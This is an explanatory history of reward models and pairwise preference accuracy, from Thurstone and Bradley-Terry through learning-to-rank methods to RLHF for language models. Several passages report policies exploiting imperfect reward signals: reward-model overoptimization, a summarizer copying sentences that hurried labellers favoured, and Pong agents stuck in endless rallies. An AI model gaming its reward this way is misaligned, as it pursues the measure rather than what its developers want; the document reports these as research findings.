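# How Pairwise Preference Accuracy Became the Standard Test of Reward Models

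## What a reward model does and what pairwise accuracy measures

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to an AI system's answer to a prompt. Developers build one by asking people which of two answers is better and fitting the scores to those choices. They then use the scores to improve another system, usually a language model, either by training it to write higher-scoring answers or by having it write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Researchers call this system the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The whole training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

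Pairwise accuracy is the usual measure of a reward model's quality. It is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people or another trusted judge labelled better. Random guessing scores 50% on average, and a model that ranks every pair correctly scores 100%.

RLHF exists because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to write down what makes it good. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) examined this problem using summaries of Reddit posts. Training a model to imitate human-written summaries does not teach it to distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a slightly different synonym. ROUGE, the standard automatic metric, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with human labellers about 57% of the time on summaries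 from models trained only by imitation, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained with human feedback. The learned reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time on summaries from the feedback-trained model.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the procedure to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to produce InstructGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats their three-stage recipe as the foundation of modern RLHF.

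The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by a team of about 40 contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model could follow instructions reasonably well, and it was the starting point for all the later steps.

Next, the labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking was a quick way to gather comparisons. The researchers then built the reward model by taking a copy of the fine-tuned language model, removing the final layer that predicts words, and training the rest to output a single number. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest policy.

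In the last stage, the policy generated answers to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. No person judged these answers during training. The labellers' preferences reached the policy only through the reward model, so its errors became part of the training target. Even so, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

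Developers usually repeat these stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that production teams keep updating the preference data and the reward model as the policy changes.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

A labeller's choice yields a winner and a loser, while the reward model has to output a number. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised for paired comparisons long before there were language models to compare. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is then

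P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The chance that one answer is preferred over the other depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for an answer that leads by 1 point, and 95% for one that leads by 3 points.

To fit the scores, developers choose the reward model's parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the average, over all labelled pairs, of

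loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer).

The loss depends on the size of the gap between the two scores. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by 1 point, and 0.05 when it leads by 3. More confident mistakes produce larger losses, 1.31 when the preferred answer trails by 1 point and 3.05 when it trails by 3.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

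### Two ways to use the scores

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is kept. This leaves the policy unchanged but requires generating n times as much text for each answer delivered. A related method, rejection sampling, also trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring answers.

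The other common way to optimise a reward model's score is reinforcement learning, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) names alongside best-of-n as typical. The best-known algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. PPO then makes that answer more likely in future if the score is above its estimate for the prompt, and less likely if the score is below it. The difference between the score and the estimate, called the advantage, determines how strongly PPO adjusts the likelihood. The size of the score therefore enters the calculation directly, unlike in best-of-n.

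Taking several such steps on the same batch of answers can wreck a policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by clipping the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one. With the paper's preferred setting, the objective stops rewarding increases in a good action's probability once it has risen by 20%, and decreases in a bad action's probability once it has fallen by 20%. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without clipping averaged −0.39.

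Clipping restrains each update, but many small updates can still carry a policy a long way. RLHF therefore usually adds a second restraint that ties the policy to its starting point. The policy receives, for answer y to prompt x,

total reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) ),

where π is the policy's current probability of giving that answer, π₀ is the probability under the policy that training began with, and β sets the strength of the restraint. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely as it was. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the answer loses 0.3 points. Averaged over the answers that the policy gives, the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the deduction is accordingly called the KL penalty. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still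 used one in 2026.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are most trustworthy. They also trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

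That decline is called overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes it using a policy that maximises the reward model's score while keeping its KL divergence from the starting policy below a limit K. As K grows, the gold reward, which is treated as the true reward, first rises and then falls.

### What pairwise accuracy counts

Pairwise accuracy leaves the policy out altogether. It needs only a set of answer pairs with labels:

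accuracy = (pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher score) / (all pairs).

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy more carefully, for a given prompt and a given way of drawing pairs of answers to it. Accuracy is the probability that the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers has the same sign (plus, minus or zero) as the difference between their gold rewards. A reward model's accuracy therefore depends on how the pairs are drawn, and a set of easy pairs will make the model look better than it is.

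Disagreement among labellers also sets a practical limit on accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and measured accuracy on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out groups and 72.4% on the labellers whose choices had gone into training, both close to the rate at which labellers agreed.

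Pairwise accuracy depends on the sign of each score gap, not its size. Applying any strictly increasing function f to the scores leaves accuracy unchanged, because if r(A) is greater than r(B), then f(r(A)) is greater than f(r(B)). For example, f could multiply all the scores by 1,000 or compress them into the range between 0 and 0.001. It could even differ from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, does depend on the size of the gap. Widening a correct gap from 1 to 3 cuts the loss on that pair from 0.31 to 0.05.

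Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure how much better one answer is than the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a pairwise label may not show how strongly a person preferred one answer to the other. A reward model that prefers dangerous medical advice to sound advice makes one error, the same as if it preferred a slightly clumsy sentence to a slightly smoother one.

### Four answers and three reward models

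Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, with true quality 4, 3, 2 and 1. The answers form six pairs.

Reward model P swaps the top two, with scores of 4 for B, 3 for A, 2 for C and 1 for D. Reward model Q swaps the bottom two, with scores of 4 for A, 3 for B, 2 for D and 1 for C. Each gets one of the six pairs wrong, so each has an accuracy of 5/6. Reward model R gives A, B, C and D scores of 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. These scores barely differ, but they are in the right order, so R's accuracy is 6/6.

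The table gives the average true quality of the answers produced when each reward model is used for best-of-n and for training. Without a reward model, the average would be 2.50. For best-of-n, we assume that the policy offers n different answers out of the four, with every combination equally likely. For training, we assume that the policy starts out giving each answer a quarter of the time and that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective with β = 1. At that optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β).

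| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-2 | Best-of-3 | Best-of-4 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (top two swapped) | 5/6 | 3.17 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 3.09 |
| Q (bottom two swapped) | 5/6 | 3.17 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.44 |
| R (right order, tiny gaps) | 6/6 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 2.50 |

P and Q are equally good for best-of-2, where each picks the worse answer in one of the six possible pairs and loses one point of quality on that pair. In best-of-4, the best answer is always among the candidates. P always picks the second best instead, while Q picks the best because its confusion about the two worst answers no longer matters. P's row also shows a small case of overoptimization, with quality rising from 2.50 to 3.25 as the number of candidates grows, then falling to 3.00 at best-of-4.

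Mistakes at the bottom of the ranking can also do harm. Suppose D is a disastrous answer with a true quality of −20. Both models still have a pairwise accuracy of 5/6, and best-of-2 under P still averages 3.17, because P ranks D last and D is never selected. Under Q the average falls to −0.33, because Q ranks D above C and D is selected whenever the two are paired.

R is perfect for best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters. But it is nearly useless for training with this penalty, because the probability of the best answer rises only from 25% to 25.04%. Multiplying R's scores by 1,000 would raise the trained policy's average quality to 3.49, the best in the column, without changing R's accuracy.

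If a reward model's scores are far apart only on answers that the policy almost never gives, reward variance is low, and Razin and colleagues prove that this can make training extremely slow even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. They note that developers commonly rescale the scores, but a single rescaling cannot help much in this case.

### The question behind the measure

Researchers had noted this mismatch by 2023. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers learn the reward from comparisons but use it to train an agent, and warns that this discrepancy may lead to suboptimal policies. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) avoids the problem in its theory by judging a learned reward on the policy it produces.

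That is the more direct test, but it takes far more compute. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for most of a year, to train one policy of 6.7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. Measuring pairwise accuracy only requires scoring each answer in a test set once. It is a useful substitute only if it tracks the results of the direct test, and the four answers above show that it need not. This leaves the question of when a reward model's accuracy at ordering answers shows how well it will improve a policy.

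## 1927 to 2010: paired comparisons in psychology, statistics and web search

The mathematics behind reward models is about a century old. Between 1927 and 1960, psychologists, chess players and food scientists who wanted to turn judgments of the form "this one is better" into numbers arrived at much the same formula several times. They used it to score a fixed set of things that people had already compared. Search engines later had to score web pages that nobody had compared, and researchers then began to count how many unseen pairs a program put in the right order.

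### Thurstone: measuring without a ruler

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities for which no physical instrument exists, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions will not always choose the same one. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the samples are in quality. In his model, the impression each sample makes varies from one occasion to the next, and the judge picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. The samples are therefore close together on the scale if the choices split almost evenly, and far apart if nearly all the choices go one way.

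Thurstone spaced the scale so that the impressions of each sample follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. His law is then

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

where S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the two samples, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the impressions of each one fluctuate, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations. The share of judgments that favour sample 1 determines x₁₂, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it.

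In this form the equation has too many unknowns to solve, so Thurstone set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest assumes that σ is the same for every sample and r is zero. With σ as the unit, the distance is then 1.41 times x₁₂. If a judge prefers A to B 76% of the time, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and A lies one unit above B. If the judge also prefers B to C 76% of the time, A should lie two units above C, and the judge should prefer A to C about 92% of the time, which an experimenter can check. Thurstone later wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that the law's merit was that it used a subjective unit but produced measurements that could still fail a test of consistency.

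### Zermelo, Bradley and Terry: uneven tournaments and tired tasters

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician better known for his work on set theory, published a paper on rating chess players in 1929. Adding up points is enough to rank players when everyone plays everyone else equally often, but in an uneven tournament a player can collect points by meeting weak opponents. Zermelo therefore gave each player a strength u, set the chance that player r defeats player s at u_r / (u_r + u_s), and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, and the logarithm of u corresponds to the reward model's score.

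Suppose A wins three games out of four against B, and B wins two out of three against C. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 reproduce both results. They also give A a 6/7 (86%) chance of beating C, whom A has never played.

Glickman (2013), in *Introductory note to 1928*, describes how Zermelo dealt with two difficulties. If one group of players has lost every game against another, the losers' best-fitting strengths shrink towards zero relative to the winners'. If two groups have never met, the results may leave no way to compare them. Zermelo also proved that in a balanced tournament, provided the players do not split into such groups, his method ranks players in the same order as their total scores. Zermelo's paper had little immediate influence. According to David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, statisticians noticed it only in the mid-1960s.

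By then Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the same model in 1952 for a different purpose. Bradley worked on taste tests at an agricultural research station in Virginia. Bradley (1953) explained in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* that numerical scores are unreliable in such tests. Some tasters use the whole scale and others only part of it, and a wide gap between two samples can shrink when a better third sample is added. Tasters also tire, which limits how many samples they can judge at a sitting. Asking which of two samples is better avoids much of this trouble.

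The main question for Bradley and Terry was whether tasters had any preference at all. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley retold an example from the 1952 paper, in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Each judge compared each pair of diets five times. When the results were combined, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which is no real evidence of a difference. But the judges did have preferences, and they disagreed with each other. One chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10.

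Bradley also tested whether the model fitted. In a study of four versions of a product, tasters made 372 comparisons but never compared version 3 with version 4. The fitted strengths implied that version 1 should have beaten version 2 about 24 times out of 140, and it had won 28 times. Bradley added up such discrepancies over all the pairs and found no reason to doubt the model. He checked the model on the same comparisons he had used to estimate the strengths, because he wanted to know whether four strengths adequately summarized the data in hand. A machine learning researcher today would hold some comparisons back to test the model.

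### Luce and Elo: larger choices and changing players

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the rule beyond pairs in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). In Luce's choice rule, the probability of choosing an item from any set is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. If A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, people offered all three choose A 67% of the time, B 22% and C 11%. They choose A three times as often as B whether or not C is available.

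Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, had a practical problem to solve for the United States Chess Federation. It had to rate a large and growing membership whose abilities changed, with calculations simple enough to repeat after every event. Elo's answer was to adjust each rating by a small amount:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score).

The expected score depends on the difference between the two players' ratings. Elo based it on the normal distribution, as Thurstone had, and set one standard deviation of a player's performance at 200 points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent therefore has an expected score of 76%, the same figure as for one unit on Thurstone's scale. If K is 32, that player gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. The federation adopted the system in 1960, and the World Chess Federation followed in 1970.

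Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, called a ranking list the obvious purpose of any rating system, with some estimate of relative strength as the next step. He also checked his forecasts against results from three U.S. Open tournaments with 1,514 entrants. Players' scores over twelve rounds differed from the expected scores with a standard deviation of 1.65 points, and he calculated that chance alone should produce slightly less than 1.73. This tests whether the expected scores are right on average, not how often the higher-rated player wins. Among closely matched players, the favourite wins only a little more than half the time even if every rating is perfect.

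All these methods estimate a separate number for each player, pork roast or handwriting sample, so they cannot rate one until somebody has compared it with another. Elo advised that most players should have fairly good ratings once they had met thirty different opponents.

### Scoring things that nobody has compared

The solution is to calculate an item's score from its measurable properties. Statisticians had already tried this. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley-Terry model* describes a version by A. Springall in which the logarithm of an item's strength is a weighted sum of measured variables. Once the weights have been estimated from the comparisons, a new item can be scored from its measurements.

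Search engines made this essential, because people keep typing new queries and any query may match thousands of pages. Researchers called the problem learning to rank. Their programs learned to score a page for a given query from features such as the number of words the two had in common.

In *Large margin rank boundaries for ordinal regression* (2000), Ralf Herbrich, Thore Graepel and Klaus Obermayer trained a model on pairs of examples with known grades. Their method also learned the boundaries between grades.

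Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), collected pairs more cheaply, from records of which search results people clicked. Users see only the first few results and pick the most promising of those, so a click doesn't prove that a page is relevant. But if a user clicks on results 1, 3 and 7, they have probably seen result 2 and passed over it, so result 3 is probably better than result 2. By the same reasoning, result 7 is probably better than results 2, 4, 5 and 6. Joachims trained a program to rank results so that they agreed with as many of these preferences as possible. After a couple of hundred training examples, it outperformed Google for the users in his experiment.

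Joachims measured how well a ranking matched the ideal one with Kendall's tau, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of misordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Five pages form ten pairs. If three of those pairs are in the wrong order, tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, and pairwise accuracy is 70%. When there are no ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one. Joachims justified the choice by proving that the number of misordered pairs sets a lower bound on average precision, a common measure of search quality.

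Freund, Iyer and colleagues (2003) presented RankBoost in *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences*. The algorithm combines many weak rankings into a better one, for example by using other viewers' film ratings to predict which films a new viewer will like. They measured its error as the weighted share of pairs it put in the wrong order. If all pairs have equal weight, this is one minus the pairwise accuracy, with ties counted as errors. They wrote explicitly that the real purpose was to rank items that had not appeared in training, since a recommendation is useful only for a film the viewer has not seen.

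### RankNet

Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, applied this approach to neural networks. They kept the training pairs of Herbrich and his co-authors but dropped the boundaries between grades, because a search engine only has to put the pages in order. Their system, RankNet, is a neural network that takes the features of one page for one query as input and outputs a single score. Scoring pages separately saves time, because a thousand pages require only a thousand scores, instead of the 499,500 comparisons needed to compare every pair.

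RankNet subtracts the score of page j from the score of page i to get o. It then puts o into the logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model to get P, the probability that page i should rank higher.

The training data supply a target probability T for the same pair, and the cost is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from its target:

C = −T log P − (1 − T) log(1 − P).

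When page i is labeled as better, T is 1 and the cost reduces to −log P. OpenAI's researchers later used this loss to train reward models for summaries.

The more general form also allows for uncertainty, since T can be 0.5 for two pages of equal merit or the share of judges who preferred the first page. In a test on artificial data, training on ties made little difference. With the largest training set, accuracy was 69.0% without ties and 68.8% with them.

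The loss grows roughly linearly with the size of the mistake. A pair scored in the wrong order by 10 points adds about 10 to the loss, whereas squared error would add about 100. Burges and colleagues expected this to make training less sensitive to mistaken labels.

RankNet's developers noted its resemblance to Bradley and Terry's model but considered that model's assumptions too restrictive. Because the Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive strength, no item can be certain to beat another, so the model cannot represent a ranking in which A always beats B and B always beats C. RankNet accepts target probabilities of 1, and training then pushes the scores further apart. But its predicted probabilities come from the same formula and only approach 1. They must also be consistent with one another, as Thurstone's were. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability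 0.6, then A must beat C with probability 0.69.

During training, each pair pushes the better page's score up and the worse page's score down by the same amount. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) gives this amount, in its simplest form, as 1 / (1 + e^o), where o is the better page's lead in score. The push is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the better page leads by 3 points, and 0.95 when it trails by 3. The total push on a page is the sum of the pushes from all its pairs.

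### How Burges and colleagues tested it

Burges and colleagues first tested RankNet on artificial data, for which they knew the right answers. They generated random vectors, which are lists of numbers, with 50 numbers each to stand in for pages. In one experiment a random neural network graded the vectors into six levels of relevance, and in another a random polynomial did. They then trained RankNet on some of the vectors and measured the percentage of pairs it ordered correctly among vectors it had not seen.

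| Training vectors | 100 | 500 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network grades, linear model | 82.39 | 88.86 | 89.91 | 90.06 |
| Network grades, two-layer model | 82.29 | 88.80 | 96.94 | 97.67 |
| Polynomial grades, linear model | 59.63 | 66.68 | 68.30 | 69.00 |
| Polynomial grades, two-layer model | 59.54 | 66.97 | 68.56 | 69.27 |

This is pairwise accuracy in its modern form, reported under the heading "Test Pairwise % Correct". It suited the experiment, which tested whether the network could learn a known ordering from pairs. With enough data, the two-layer model almost recovered the ordering produced by another network. The polynomial's ordering was much harder to learn, and the extra layer barely helped.

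The second test used 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, with up to 1,000 pages for each. Human raters had graded some of the pages from 1 (poor match) to 5 (excellent match). Burges and colleagues trained RankNet on about 3.5 million pairs but switched to a different measure to judge the results, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) over the first 15 pages of each list. The two-layer RankNet scored 0.488 and the linear version 0.477, a difference that was not statistically significant. The best of the four competing methods scored 0.460. Raters had graded only about 1% of the test pages, and Burges and colleagues thought this partly explained the low scores, because a good page that nobody had graded counted as worthless.

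### NDCG: giving more weight to the top of the list

NDCG reflects the way people read search results, starting at the top and soon stopping. The calculation begins with discounted cumulative gain:

DCG = sum over ranks i of (2^label − 1) / log(1 + i).

The numerator is the value of the page at rank i. With labels from 0 to 4, the values are 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15, so one excellent page is worth more than several fair ones. The denominator reduces the value of pages further down the list. With base-2 logarithms, a page at rank 1 keeps its full value, one at rank 3 keeps half and one at rank 15 keeps a quarter. NDCG is the total divided by the highest DCG possible for that query, so a perfect list scores 1.

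Suppose a search engine ranks a worthless page directly above an excellent one. The mistake lowers DCG by about 5.5 points if the pages are at ranks 1 and 2, but by only about 0.09 if they are at ranks 14 and 15. Pairwise accuracy counts one error in both cases.

### Thirteen errors, then eleven

Burges's 2010 report illustrates the conflict with a list of pages, each either relevant or irrelevant. The list starts with thirteen pairwise errors, meaning pairs in which an irrelevant page ranks above a relevant one. Burges then moves the top page, which is relevant, down three places and the lowest relevant page up five. The number of errors falls to eleven, but the top of the list is now worse.

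The numbers fit a list with two relevant pages, at ranks 1 and 15. The first has no pages above it, and the second has thirteen irrelevant pages above it. After the move, the relevant pages are at ranks 4 and 10, with three and eight irrelevant pages above them, so five pairs have been corrected and three spoiled. If the list has 16 pages, pairwise accuracy rises from 15 out of 28 (54%) to 17 out of 28 (61%).

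NDCG instead falls sharply. The best possible list, with the relevant pages at ranks 1 and 2, has a DCG of 1.63. The original list has a DCG of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its NDCG is 0.77. After the change, DCG is 0.43 + 0.29 = 0.72 and NDCG is 0.44. Users who used to find a relevant page at once now have to look past three irrelevant ones, and few will ever see the improvement at rank 10.

### LambdaRank

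The usual methods cannot train a neural network directly on NDCG, which would be the obvious remedy. They make small changes to the network's parameters in the direction that improves the result. NDCG gives them no slope to follow, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the pages in the same order and NDCG unchanged. When two pages do swap places, NDCG jumps.

Burges and his co-workers got round this by specifying the pushes directly. Their method, LambdaRank, calculates RankNet's push for each pair and multiplies it by the amount that NDCG would change if the two pages swapped places:

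push = 1 / (1 + e^o) × |change in NDCG|.

In the thirteen-error list, swapping the relevant page at rank 1 with the page at rank 2 would change NDCG by 0.23, while swapping the relevant page at rank 15 with the page at rank 14 would change it by only 0.004. The three pairs that the move spoiled have a combined weight of 0.88, and the five it corrected have a combined weight of 0.07. Under RankNet, the move is a gain of two pairs, but under LambdaRank's weights, the loss is more than thirteen times the gain.

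Nobody had derived these pushes from NDCG itself, so Burges and his co-workers had to check that they improved it. They took a trained model, shifted its parameters slightly in many random directions and measured NDCG each time. If NDCG falls in all of 459 random directions, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would improve it. Burges reports that models trained this way reach such a local peak in NDCG. The method also works for other measures of search quality if the change in the chosen measure replaces the change in NDCG. In 2010 a group of models based on LambdaMART, a version of the method that uses decision trees, won the main track of Yahoo's public ranking competition.

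According to Burges, RankNet could also do well on NDCG without these weights if developers measured NDCG on separate validation queries during training and used it to decide when to stop. With either method, search researchers trained on pairs but judged the whole ranked list. Burges did not object to counting pairwise errors when the developer's goal was to minimise them.

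## 2011 to 2023: preference accuracy enters the training of language models

Search researchers could judge a learned score by the pairs it ordered correctly or by the ranked list it produced. Researchers who trained robots and game-playing programs from human comparisons could judge it more directly by watching what the trained agent did, as they did in the best-known early experiments. Accuracy on held-out pairs became more important after 2019, when the policies were large language models and were expensive to train.

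### Judging the agent

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a method for learning a policy from human preferences in 2011 and another in 2012. They asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli published their own method in 2012, which also relied on hand-coded features but used a program in place of a human judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes both lines of work as forerunners of its own.

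Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-coded features with neural networks and hired contractors to make the comparisons. The contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They said which clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds. The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the sum of those scores was used as the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula.

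The researchers made one change to this formula because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the better clip is obvious. They assumed that 10% of answers were random, so a probability of P under the usual formula becomes 0.9P + 0.05, which never exceeds 95%. This limits the amount a single mistaken label can add to the loss to at most 3.0, when it would otherwise have no upper limit.

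They also held back about 37% of the comparisons from each reward model they trained. They adjusted the strength of regularization, a penalty that discourages a network from memorising its training data, to keep the loss on the held-back comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. The researchers used the held-back comparisons to tune the reward model, but judged success by the agent's behaviour.

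Each standard benchmark task has a built-in reward, so the researchers could hide it from the agent and later use it as the gold reward to measure the agent's behaviour exactly. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched conventionally trained ones on all eight robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent outperformed one trained on the game's own score in the driving game Enduro, but never got past the first level of Qbert.

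With 1,400 comparisons generated from the true reward, the robot agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it assigned value to behaviour that usually leads to success. Pairwise accuracy measured against the true reward could not have revealed this advantage, because the true reward scores 100% by definition.

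Some tasks had no built-in reward. In one, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. They judged the result by watching the robot.

They also found that when all the comparisons came from the start of training, agents playing Pong, a simple table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. These agents played endless identical rallies. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that the early clips did not cover, so testing the reward model on more of those clips might well not have revealed the problem.

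Finding such failures was cheap, so there was little need for a substitute test. Training an Atari agent took about a day and cost about $25 in computing, less than the roughly $36 that the 5,000 labels would cost at the US minimum wage.

### Separating the reward model from the policy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The tasks were to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

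They had first tried asking for ratings from 1 to 10 and ran into much the same trouble as Bradley with his tasters. Good labellers used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the policy changed. The researchers therefore showed labellers four answers and asked for the best one, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more answers. The loss for each choice was

loss = −log( e^r(chosen answer) / sum of e^r over all four answers ).

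This is Luce's choice rule with e^r as the strength of each answer. With two answers instead of four, it becomes the Bradley-Terry loss.

Ziegler and colleagues judged their policies by asking people to compare the outputs. With 5,000 labels, people preferred the trained model's continuations to those of the original model in 88% of comparisons for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. The summaries seemed to do even better, with labellers preferring them to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts.

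That result made the researchers suspicious. The policy was copying whole sentences, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and a hurried labeller can check for copying quickly. The researchers concluded that their labellers had been judging something other than the quality they wanted. More labels from the same people would not have exposed the problem, because a reward model could predict those labels perfectly and still reward copying.

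The labels were also inconsistent. Two labellers picked the same one of four answers 38% of the time when judging cheerfulness and 46% when judging Reddit summaries, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues blamed part of this on their procedure. They had collected labels while the policy was training and retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and they often discovered bad labels only after a run had finished. They recommended collecting a batch of comparisons, training a reward model, freezing it, training the policy, and then starting again. Researchers could then improve the reward model separately from the policy, and a frozen reward model is also easy to test.

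In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, began collecting comparisons in batches for their work on Reddit summaries. They reduced the number of summaries in each comparison to two. They traced their approach to reward modelling to learning to rank, citing Joachims's work on search clicks among other sources.

The researchers took much more care over the labels. They gave new labellers paid training with feedback on their choices, and answered questions in a shared chat room. On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The labellers had therefore learned the researchers' standard about as well as anyone could, and the remaining disagreement came largely from the difficulty of the task. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%.

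### What researchers did with the number

With a frozen reward model and a fixed set of labelled pairs, researchers could try many ideas without training a policy. Stiennon and colleagues first used held-out comparisons to choose the reward model. They trained versions with at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random starting points, and kept the one that did best on validation data. To compare these versions, they used only labels in which the labeller was confident enough that the label should match a researcher's choice 80% of the time.

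They also used accuracy to decide where to put their resources. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. Over the whole range, data added roughly 3 points and size added 11. Training a policy for each of the seven sizes would have taken more than six years on one GPU, assuming each took 320 GPU-days, as their 6.7-billion-parameter policy did.

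Researchers at the AI company Anthropic extended this approach to a general assistant. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. For the comparisons about helpfulness, they fitted the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 100 billion) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

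where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about 1 point, as it did for summaries, but doubling the model adds only about half a point. The formula did not carry over to other data. When the researchers trained on the Reddit summaries, accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with several billion.

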